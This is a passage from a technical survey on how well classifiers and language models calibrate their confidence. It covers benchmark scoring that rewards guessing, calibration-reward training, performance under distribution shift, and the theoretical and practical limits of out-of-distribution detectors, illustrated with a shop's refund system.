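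Suppose a model produces the logits 4, 1 and 0 both for familiar photographs, where "dog" is right 94% of the time, and for sketches in a new style, where it is right only 50% of the time. Any temperature T gives both kinds of picture the same probability. If the labelled cases are all photographs, the developer will keep T at 1, and the sketches will also get a probability of 0.94. If half the labelled cases are sketches, "dog" is right in 72% of cases overall, and a T of about 2.1 gives a probability of 0.72. The model is then perfectly calibrated on the mixture for these logits, but its confidence is 22 points below its accuracy on photographs and 22 points above its accuracy on sketches.

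More flexible formulas do no better if they use only the logits, because they still give the same output whenever the logits are the same. Separating the photographs from the sketches requires other information, such as the picture itself or the activations in earlier layers.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing is therefore the best policy however small p is. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the ones that guess.

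Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint prints 2 here, which does not match its own formula.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 70% chance it loses 0.2, so it should abstain.

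Under this rule with t = 0.75, system A in the table would answer only the five questions on which it has 90% confidence. It would get four right and one wrong, for a score of 4 − 3 = 1. Systems B and C would abstain on every question and score 0, which is still better than the −6 that any of the three would get by answering everything. Rescaling C's confidence could let it do as well as A. Rescaling can't help B, because B's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

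Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because otherwise no single policy is best, and developers would argue about how heavily to penalise mistakes. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, which varies with the use. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, adds that a few tests that penalise guessing will not be enough while the main scoreboards keep rewarding guessing.

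The arithmetic shows what a model that maximises its score would do, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from the way tests are scored. Kalai and colleagues also give other reasons for errors. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from its first stage of training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern that the model could use to work them out.

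### Rewarding calibration in training

The effect of rewards is easier to test in training, where researchers can change the reward and keep everything else the same. Reasoning models usually go through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues had the model also state a confidence q, and changed the reward to

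R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with full confidence now earns −1, while a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Both terms of the reward are necessary. Without the c at the front, a model could get the highest possible reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

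Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with accompanying paragraphs, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. With the usual reward, the model got 63.0% right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, as one would expect from a model that claims to be about 100% sure of everything. With RLCR, it got 62.1% right, its ECE fell to 0.03 and its AUROC rose to 0.69. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only lowered its ECE to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the instruction.

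RLCR had less of an advantage in mathematics. It and a separate classifier trained to predict errors both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier had a better AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.67). RLCR's ECE was far higher on question sets unlike those in training, which the next section covers.

Weighting votes by confidence doesn't always improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues drew several answers from their RLCR model and weighted each one's vote by its stated confidence, which gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models not trained with RLCR, using signals such as answer probabilities, output length and hedging words. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons, and the weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. The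 difference between the two studies may be due to RLCR training or to the use of stated percentages as weights.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can state its confidence before or after it works out an answer, and the right number may differ. Suppose a model solves a problem in six of every ten attempts. Before an attempt, the right confidence is 60%. Afterwards, its confidence should ideally be higher for the six successful attempts than for the four failures.

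Finlay and colleagues therefore trained their models to give both an early and a late confidence. Their method, CALIBER, rewards the early number for matching the share of attempts on that problem that succeed, and the late number for matching the outcome of the attempt itself. On mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's late confidence had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that asked for confidence only once. The 30-billion-parameter model barely improved on the best rival (0.022 compared with 0.023), although that rival was the method with almost constant confidence. Finlay and colleagues used the same test problems to choose which version of each model to report, so all of these figures may make calibration look somewhat better than it is.

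The models used their own reasoning to revise their confidence, but only slightly. On three sets of questions unlike those in training, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by an average of 3.6 points when it was wrong.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, show that scoring one kind of confidence against the other's target can make a perfect number look bad. Take a question that a model gets right 70% of the time, and a confidence of 0.7. As an estimate of the model's chance of success, this has no error at all. Scored against individual answers, its average Brier score is

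0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

The whole 0.21 comes from the randomness of the answers. Yang and colleagues prove that the two scores always differ by exactly this variance.

The shirt shop could use both kinds of confidence. An estimate made from the customer's message alone could help staff decide whether to give her request to the system or handle it themselves. Once the system has drafted a refusal, they need to know how likely that refusal is to be correct. Staff can't judge this from a high success rate on similar messages if she is the one customer whose shirt arrived torn.

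## Does confidence stay accurate when the cases change?

Most of the calibration figures in the previous section come from test cases similar to those developers used to train or adjust the confidence. A shop that acts on every refusal the system gives with 95% confidence also needs that figure to be accurate for next month's requests, which may come from different customers or concern different faults.

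### Distorted photographs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs, then tested them on photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. The correct labels stayed the same, so this was covariate shift. Calibration worsened as the distortion grew, because confidence did not fall as fast as accuracy. This happened with every method the researchers used to produce the confidence.

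Temperature scaling tuned on ordinary photographs worked well on those and on slightly distorted ones, but its calibration error rose steeply with heavier distortion. In a model that predicts ad clicks, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score on altered inputs than no adjustment.

Confidence stayed most accurate in ensembles, which are groups of networks that start from different random values and train separately on the same data. An ensemble's confidence is the average of its networks' probabilities. Training makes the networks agree on familiar cases, but they may disagree on others because of what D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification. If five networks are each 95% confident, but three choose "dog" and two choose "cat", the average probability of "dog" is at most 59%. Five networks gave most of the benefit, while doubling the width of a single network didn't help with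 heavier distortion. Ensembles can't correct a mistake that all their members make, and their calibration still worsened as distortion grew.

These networks are now old, but newer ones still become overconfident during training. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked calibration while training image classifiers and adapting language models such as Llama 3 8B to multiple-choice questions. Calibration error reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy barely improved. One classifier was best calibrated after 60 of its 200 passes through the training images. By the end of training, it was almost as confident about the images it had been unsure of at that stage as it was about the rest. Xie and colleagues propose penalising a network for moving too far from its early predictions. They measured calibration on undistorted images, so a network may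 already be overconfident before the cases change.

Some inputs have no right label. When Ovadia and colleagues gave pictures of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods still produced high confidence. Their text classifiers, however, were generally less certain about text unrelated to their training.

### Why a classifier can be certain far from its training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that high confidence on very distant inputs follows from the way many classifiers work. A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many convex regions, and inside each region its logits are linear functions of the input. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The line can pass through each region only once, so beyond some distance it stays in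 a single region forever. There, the logit for class i is

z_i = α(v_i · x) + a_i

where v_i and a_i are constants for that region. The gap between the logits of two classes is

z_i − z_j = α(v_i − v_j) · x + (a_i − a_j)

If class k has the largest value of v_i · x, its lead over every other class eventually grows in proportion to α. Its probability is therefore

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(−(z_k − z_j))) → 1

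For example, if there are two classes and the gap is 0.5α − 1, the confidence is 73% at α = 4, 98% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 20. Confidence approaches 100% as α grows unless there is an exact tie for the largest v_i · x. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because the gap still grows without limit after it is divided by a fixed number. The network becomes certain even if x is meaningless, because the argument doesn't depend on what the input shows.

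Kang, Setlur and colleagues found almost the opposite in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs often drifted towards a constant close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, that means giving each class a probability equal to its frequency in training, or 10% each for ten equally common classes.

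We can see how this happens by writing the logits as z = Wh + b, where h is the list of activations just before the last layer. Familiar images contain many patterns the network has learned to respond to, which makes h large. An unfamiliar image may contain few of them, and then h is small and z stays close to the constant b.

Both results can hold for the same network because they concern different ways of moving away from the training data. Multiplying an image by α strengthens every pattern in it, so the logits eventually grow with α. A real sketch or blurred photograph has pixel values in the normal range but may contain fewer of the learned patterns. The network could have low confidence on the sketch and very high confidence on a photograph from a broken camera that multiplies every pixel value by a hundred. The proof doesn't apply directly to most language models, which rescale their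 activations before the last layer and so limit how large the logits can become.

The drift towards a constant is only a tendency, as the digit networks' confidence about letters shows. The constant is also not always cautious. If a shop refused 95% of the requests in its training data, the constant is a refusal with 95% confidence. And a customer's message in everyday English saying her shirt arrived torn isn't far from the training data in either sense.

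### From mathematics to other questions

Finlay and colleagues trained their CALIBER models on mathematics problems and tested them on three other sets of questions: GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The table shows results for the confidence the models stated after answering.

| Questions | 7B accuracy | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B accuracy | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
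|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

The larger model was almost as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics, so good calibration can carry over to a new subject. But both models were poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, where they were right about one time in twenty and their confidence was off by 30 to 40 percentage points on average. Models trained with the usual reward, which ignores confidence, were much worse still, with an expected calibration error of 0.79 for the smaller model and 0.94 for the larger one.

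Calibration and ranking didn't change together. On TriviaQA, both models' ECE rose, but they still ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as in mathematics. On GPQA, the smaller model's ECE was still moderate, but its AUROC was only 0.585, so its confidence gave little indication of which answers were right.

Damani and colleagues' reward for calibration, RLCR, also transferred imperfectly. With Finlay and colleagues' version for the smaller model, expected calibration error was 0.09 in mathematics, but 0.15 on GPQA, 0.16 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on SimpleQA.

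A good calibration score on familiar questions can be almost meaningless. In the previous section, one method gave the larger model an ECE of 0.023 in mathematics, but 0.190, 0.183 and 0.756 on the other three sets. The model's accuracy on the four sets was 82.8%, 61.4%, 62.1% and 4.9%. Stating about 80.5% confidence for every answer would produce almost exactly these four ECE figures, so the model's confidence apparently stayed nearly the same while its accuracy changed.

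Finlay and colleagues also trained a variant of CALIBER that swapped the targets for early and late confidence. In the smaller model, this variant had a slightly better ECE than CALIBER in mathematics (0.024 compared with 0.028) but a worse one on the other three sets, including SimpleQA (0.529 compared with 0.296). A developer who compared their ECE only on familiar problems would have chosen the variant.

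Confidence can also become less accurate within a subject when the problems get harder. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on MATH500, a broad set of math problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong students. The table compares the model's stated confidence before further math training with the agreement among its repeated answers after that training.

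| Problems | Accuracy before | Stated confidence before | Accuracy after | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 79.8% | 99.5% | 86.0% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 25.0% | 97.2% | 47.3% | 57.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.7% | 97.7% | 34.7% | 60.3% |

Stated confidence barely changed while accuracy fell by 61 points. Agreement did fall on the harder problems, but on AIME 2025 it was still 26 points too high.

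### Calibrating on one set and testing on another

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tests a method that calibrates confidence without using the right answers. The method samples two answers to each question in a calibration set and checks whether they match. It uses these results to estimate how likely an answer with a given score is to agree with another answer. The score can be the model's average token probability or the output of a small classifier trained on the model's activations. The method can then assign a confidence to a new answer without repeated sampling.

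The next table gives the average ECE when the calibration and test questions came from the same set and when they came from different sets of the same general kind. Raw token probabilities and agreement among 100 new answers use no calibration set, so the change should not affect their ECE.

| Source of confidence | Mathematics, same set | Mathematics, different set | General questions, same set | General questions, different set |
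|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Recalibrated token probability | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

In mathematics, recalibrating token probabilities more than halved the calibration error when the test questions came from the same set as those used for recalibration, but increased it when they came from a different set. The classifier transferred better. Moving between groups of languages did less harm. The expected calibration error there was 0.135 for raw token probabilities, 0.081 for recalibrated ones and 0.076 for the classifier.

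All these versions are meant to predict agreement, so they can't be expected to catch an error that a model makes every time. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

The classifier is a kind of probe, and the evidence on how well probes transfer is mixed. Tan and colleagues' probes, described in the previous section, were less accurate on science questions when trained on trivia. Ni and colleagues trained a probe on answers Qwen3-8B produced while learning from about 40,000 mathematics problems. It had an average AUROC of 0.896 on five mathematics tests, and they report that its lead over other methods widened on factual questions. The probe may still have been less accurate on those questions than on mathematics, because its lead would also widen if the other methods got worse by more.

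### The same tasks with a new agent

Sometimes the tasks stay the same but the system doing them changes. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studies a program that monitors a coding agent (a language model that carries out programming tasks in many steps) and predicts whether it will succeed. A developer can use the prediction to stop a run early and save money. Using ten agents and the same 500 tasks, Cao trained the program on runs by some agents and applied it to agents not included in its training data.

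The program was usually about as well calibrated for one new agent as for another. When Cao applied one trained version to two new agents, its calibration errors typically differed by only 1.8 points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure. The two exceptions were GPT-5 mini, whose chance of success the program overestimated by about 14 points, and Claude Opus 4.6, whose chance of failure it overestimated by about 11. Both errors remained when Cao varied the training agents, the tasks and the confidence needed to stop a run.

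An average over all ten agents could easily hide errors like these, so a developer would need to check each new agent separately. The errors may also be specific to these tasks. On a second set of tasks, TerminalBench, the error for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't meet Cao's criterion for persistence. For GPT-5 mini, the program's confidence was never high enough for it to predict success, so there was no error to measure.

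### When the right answer is missing

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, the researchers added warnings that the clinical information might be incomplete. Under the strongest warning, GPT-5's average confidence fell only from 80.9% to 79.8%, and GPT-4o's from 90.9% to 89.5%. The researchers count this as a failure to recognise uncertainty. But they removed no information and accuracy stayed about the same, so calibrated confidence should have too.

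In the other, more revealing experiment, the researchers replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table leaves out Llama 3 8B because its published figures contradict each other.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence after removal | Wrong with over 80% confidence |
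|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

Confidence fell far less than it should have, and Mistral's even rose slightly. GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 80.8% of the questions, more than any other model in the table, but it was rarely very confident when it did. A user who acted only on answers with over 80% confidence would have avoided most of GPT-5's mistakes but almost none of Mistral's.

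The low rates of abstention look worse than they are because the correct answer was replaced with "insufficient information." Each question still contained all the facts about the patient, so a model that knew the answer would have had good reason to reject that option as false. "None of the above" would have been a fairer test of whether the models could reject every listed answer. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

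Tahermazandarani and colleagues didn't test questions that leave out a deciding fact. Suppose a customer writes only that her shirt is torn, and 30% of customers who send that message received the shirt torn. The system should then have about 70% confidence in a refusal based on the message alone, however certain it is about the policy.

### Longer reasoning

More reasoning might make a model surer of a mistake, because a wrong idea it writes down becomes part of the input for everything it generates next. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that this can make calibration worse even when accuracy doesn't fall. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama 3.1 8B with four different instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work.

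When the model answered directly, it was right 46.1% of the time and its confidence averaged about 95%. With the longest reasoning, it was right 73.9% of the time and its confidence averaged about 98%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore fell from 49 points to 25, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim.

The paper bases that claim on ECE instead, which it gives as 0.044 for direct answers, 0.104 for brief reasoning and 0.015 for the longest. These figures can't come from the same answers as the gaps. In ECE, errors in opposite directions don't cancel, so

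ECE ≥ |average confidence − average accuracy|

With the longest reasoning, ECE would have to be at least 0.245.

The gaps put a lower limit on how confident the model was when wrong. Even if it was 100% confident in every right answer, its average confidence in wrong answers must have been at least 0.245/0.261, or about 94%, with the longest reasoning, and at least 91% for direct answers. Confidence in wrong answers was very high in both conditions, but these limits don't show whether it rose with longer reasoning. Only 42% of the replies were usable, and the researchers note that the discarded ones may include many in which the model was unsure.

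Hiremath and Hiremath's mathematical argument assumes that a model never abandons its first idea. The large rise in accuracy makes that assumption doubtful. Althoubi's comparison, from the previous section, is better evidence that reasoning can make errors harder to spot, because wrong answers agreed more often when the same model reasoned first than when it didn't. But it didn't compare short reasoning with long reasoning. Training also matters, since Finlay and colleagues' smaller model became slightly less confident on average after reasoning its way to a wrong answer.

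### What recalibration can repair

Confidence that is too high on average is a different problem from confidence that is no longer higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a system gives half its answers 90% confidence and the other half 50%, and is perfectly calibrated on familiar cases. The table shows two ways its accuracy might fall to 40% on new cases.

| Confidence | Right, familiar cases | Right, new cases: ranking kept | Right, new cases: ranking lost |
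|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

The average confidence is 30 points too high in both situations. If the ranking still holds, a developer can label some of the new cases and use them to correct 90% to 60% and 50% to 20%. The corrected confidence is calibrated and still higher for the better answers. If the ranking is lost, the developer will have to report 40% for every answer, which is calibrated but no more useful than system B's constant 60% in the previous section.

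More labelled cases don't make recalibrated scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because any formula that preserves the order of the scores leaves that separation, measured by AUROC, unchanged. When Zollo and colleagues recalibrated token probabilities, average calibration error (ECE) across 36 combinations of model and question set fell from 0.197 to 0.069, while AUROC went from 0.655 to 0.647.

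Some of the failures above look fixable. After training, Ni and colleagues' model stated an average confidence of 96% on AIME 2024, where only 43% of its answers were right, but the AUROC was 0.88. Using some marked answers to adjust its stated confidence levels could make them quite useful. The smaller CALIBER model on GPQA, with an AUROC of 0.585, would gain much less from this and would need another source of information about its answers, such as a second model.

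The labelled cases also have to include enough from the new situation. If 60% of the answers at some confidence level are right, a sample of 100 will typically give an estimate that is off by about five percentage points. If one request in a thousand concerns a shirt that arrived torn, the shop would have to go through about 100,000 requests to find 100 such requests.

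## Can a system tell that a case lies outside its experience?

Recalibrating a system requires labelled answers from the new situation, and someone must first notice that the situation is new. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can flag new situations without labelled answers from them. It gives each input a familiarity score and flags inputs that score below a threshold, often set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Unlike the anomaly detectors described earlier, which look for an unusual process inside the network, an OOD detector tests whether the input came from a familiar source.

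### Four familiarity scores

The simplest score is the classifier's highest output probability, which every classifier already produces. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 1 and 0, it was 0.94, so a detector with a threshold of 0.8 would accept the picture. This score measures how confident the classifier is in its choice among its own labels, so it can be high for a lorry and low for an ordinary photograph of a dog beside a cat.

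The energy score uses the same logits but keeps their overall size:

energy score = T log Σ_i exp(z_i/T)

With the temperature T set to 1, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy score of log 58.3 ≈ 4.07. Logits of 1, −2 and −3 give only 1.07, although softmax assigns the top label a probability of 0.94 in both cases, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score therefore measures how strongly the input supports any of the labels. It works well when unfamiliar pictures contain few of the patterns the network has learned, which is common but not certain.

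Mahalanobis distance compares activations instead of outputs. The developer runs the training images through the network and records h, the list of activations just before the last layer. For each class c, the developer computes the average activations μ_c, and then a single matrix Σ that describes how activations vary around these averages. The distance for a new input x is

d(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

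and the detector flags x if d(x) is large. The matrix Σ⁻¹ measures every departure in units of the usual spread. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a departure of 5 adds 25 to the distance in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second. The question here is whether the network represents the input very differently from its training inputs.

A density model is usually a separate network that learns, without labels, how probable each input is under the training distribution. The detector then flags improbable inputs. This sounds like exactly the right question, but Bayes' rule shows that something is missing:

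P(unfamiliar | x) / P(familiar | x) = [p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)] × [P(unfamiliar) / P(familiar)]

The density model gives only p(x | familiar). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a training set of 1,000 dog breeds and ten cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that tracks breeds accurately will rate every dog as much more unusual than every cat, and this difference doesn't help detect an airplane.

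Their other example has a single number as input. Familiar values follow a bell curve around 0, and unfamiliar ones follow an equally wide bell curve around 2. A perfect density model flags values far from 0 in either direction, so it flags −3, although −3 is even less likely than 0 to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model that places the familiar values far below 0 rates larger inputs as more unfamiliar, and its AUROC is 0.921, the best possible.

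### Dogs that look like cats to a network

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier have a fault that better formulas can't fix, because training only teaches a classifier to tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks to 95% accuracy, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as outside those classes. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks are mostly shared by dogs, and the network's training didn't require it to learn what separates cats from dogs. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it gave to real trucks.

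A network with three classes is easy to fault, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They trained a simple linear classifier on activations from familiar and unfamiliar images, using labels that no real detector has. Even this "oracle" couldn't cleanly separate ImageNet from the more difficult sets of unfamiliar images. They call the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible, since no detector can use a difference that the activations don't contain. The word is slightly too strong, because a more flexible oracle might find differences that a linear one misses.

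Real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, mainly because they also use irrelevant features. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best separated a particular unfamiliar set from ImageNet raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set were poor for others. In one network, choosing directions to detect photographs of new kinds of object made the detector worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals in a wildlife collection. A developer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect therefore can't tell which directions to choose.

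Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to classify skin lesions, which are reddish, and then tested detectors on images with ink marks. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, although black ink looks less like anything in the training images. This is probably because the formula divides by spread, and the network's activations already vary a lot along the directions that encode colour, so a large departure there counts for less. Most of the 40 detectors they tested were worse at finding marks that didn't resemble the lesion, and the pattern remained when they recoloured the same objects digitally.

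Scores based on outputs fail for a different reason. They measure doubt about the label rather than doubt about where the input came from. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right and the network is unsure. Output scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Unfamiliar images also often produce high confidence. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold on the top probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

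### Ensembles, outliers and larger models

Many researchers treat disagreement within an ensemble as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that the members disagree about labels, and that training on more data of the familiar kind will make them agree even on inputs that are still just as unfamiliar. They tested this on a stand-in for an ensemble, a single linear layer with a range of plausible parameter values. As they added training data, the range narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse. This experiment may exaggerate the problem, because enough data will determine the few parameters of a linear layer. Large networks can agree on every familiar case and still differ on unfamiliar ones, as D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers did.

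Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images:

loss = (average loss on familiar images) + α × (average loss on outliers, with equal probability for every class as the target)

In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, this improved detection of most new kinds of object but not of handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of the ten familiar classes, because the network had learned to assign low confidence to inputs it could otherwise have classified correctly.

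Adding an explicit "none of these" class had a similar weakness. One network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "none of these." It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

Performance improved slowly as models grew larger and their training broader. On the unfamiliar photographs closest to ImageNet, the oracle's shortfall was still over five points for the largest network, which had trained on images from across the internet. Some networks improved abruptly because their earlier training included the larger image collection from which the test photographs came, so those photographs were no longer outside their training data.

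### What can't be learned from familiar cases alone

A detector is trained only on familiar cases, yet it must recognise unfamiliar ones. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines detection as learnable if some algorithm's error rate approaches the best possible as familiar examples accumulate, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be within a stated range of possibilities. The paper shows that no algorithm can do this if the range is unrestricted.

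Part of the difficulty is overlap, where the same input can come from either source. If a share π of the inputs in use is unfamiliar, the best policy is to flag x when

π p(x | unfamiliar) > (1 − π) p(x | familiar)

Training provides no information about π or p(x | unfamiliar), so the detector can't know which side is larger.

Detection can also be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar cases do not overlap. Any finite set of training cases is consistent with infinitely many distributions that differ in which other inputs count as familiar, just as the training strings were consistent with both He and Wu's position learner and its twin. For detectors based on ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but there are so many possible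 photographs that the result is of little practical help. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends the theory to the measures that researchers commonly report, and again finds that detection is impossible in some settings but not in others.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for assumptions that would make OOD detection learnable. They first slightly strengthened the earlier negative result by disproving a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They showed that even an algorithm with no preset limit on the number of examples it uses can fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap.

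A system can detect unfamiliar inputs if every one of them is more than some known distance τ from every familiar input. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training case and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as training cases accumulate. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, a developer can calculate beforehand how many training cases are enough. Detection is also possible without a fixed gap if the probability density of the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs changes smoothly.

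The gap assumption may explain why detectors work on many tests, since researchers often build these tests from sets of images that look very different. Whether a gap exists in practice depends on how we measure distance. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had almost no gap between its activations for cats and those for dogs.

### Where detectors succeed

Detectors can still be useful. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing detectors had high AUROCs for several kinds of input unlike CIFAR-10, including butterflies and handwritten digits. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector that was the only one of 21 to rank in the top three on every combination of images and network tested. It is derived from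 assumptions about how unfamiliar activations are distributed, and different assumptions lead to different detectors, much as the theory would suggest.

A user who knows that an input is novel may still not know what to do about it. A blurred photograph might need sharpening, while a butterfly needs a label the classifier doesn't have. Jaziri and colleagues found that the scores for different kinds of novelty overlapped heavily, and they prove that any single score will fail to distinguish some distributions. Average brightness, for example, stays the same when a photograph's pixels are shuffled. They propose instead recording many statistics as a generative model removes noise from the input step by step, and report that this identifies the kind of novelty much better.

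### Novelty is not error

Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer may not care whether the input was unfamiliar to the system, if the answer is right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should therefore judge a detector by whether it catches wrong answers. The table shows where this aim agrees with detecting unfamiliar inputs and where the two differ.

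| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | An unworn shirt comes back and the shop's system grants the refund | A shirt arrived torn, the customer says so in ordinary words, and the system refuses |
| Looks unfamiliar | A machine that learned from short sums correctly adds two 100-bit numbers | Lucie-7B gets a 33-digit sum wrong |

A perfect novelty detector flags the bottom row, while a perfect error detector flags the right-hand column. The novelty detector would reject the correct long sum, which makes a good system less useful. More seriously, it would accept the mistaken refusal of the torn shirt, because the words are familiar even though an exception overrides the rule.

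Detecting novel inputs can be very different from detecting wrong answers. Guérin and colleagues tested a classifier that was right on 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 80.4% of images they had moderately brightened. Given 1,000 images of each kind, a detector that flagged exactly the brightened ones would be a perfect novelty detector, with an AUROC of 1. But it would reject 804 right answers and accept 63 wrong ones, and its AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones would be only about 0.65.

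This means that some of the failures above may not be real failures. Li and colleagues also tested BART, an older language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the detectors were set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, they also accepted at least 95% of pairs drawn from image captions, so they couldn't tell the two apart. But the captions posed the same task, and BART may have judged many of them correctly, in which case accepting those was not a mistake. The ink marks on skin images are different, because Anthony and colleagues found that such marks reduced the classifier's accuracy.

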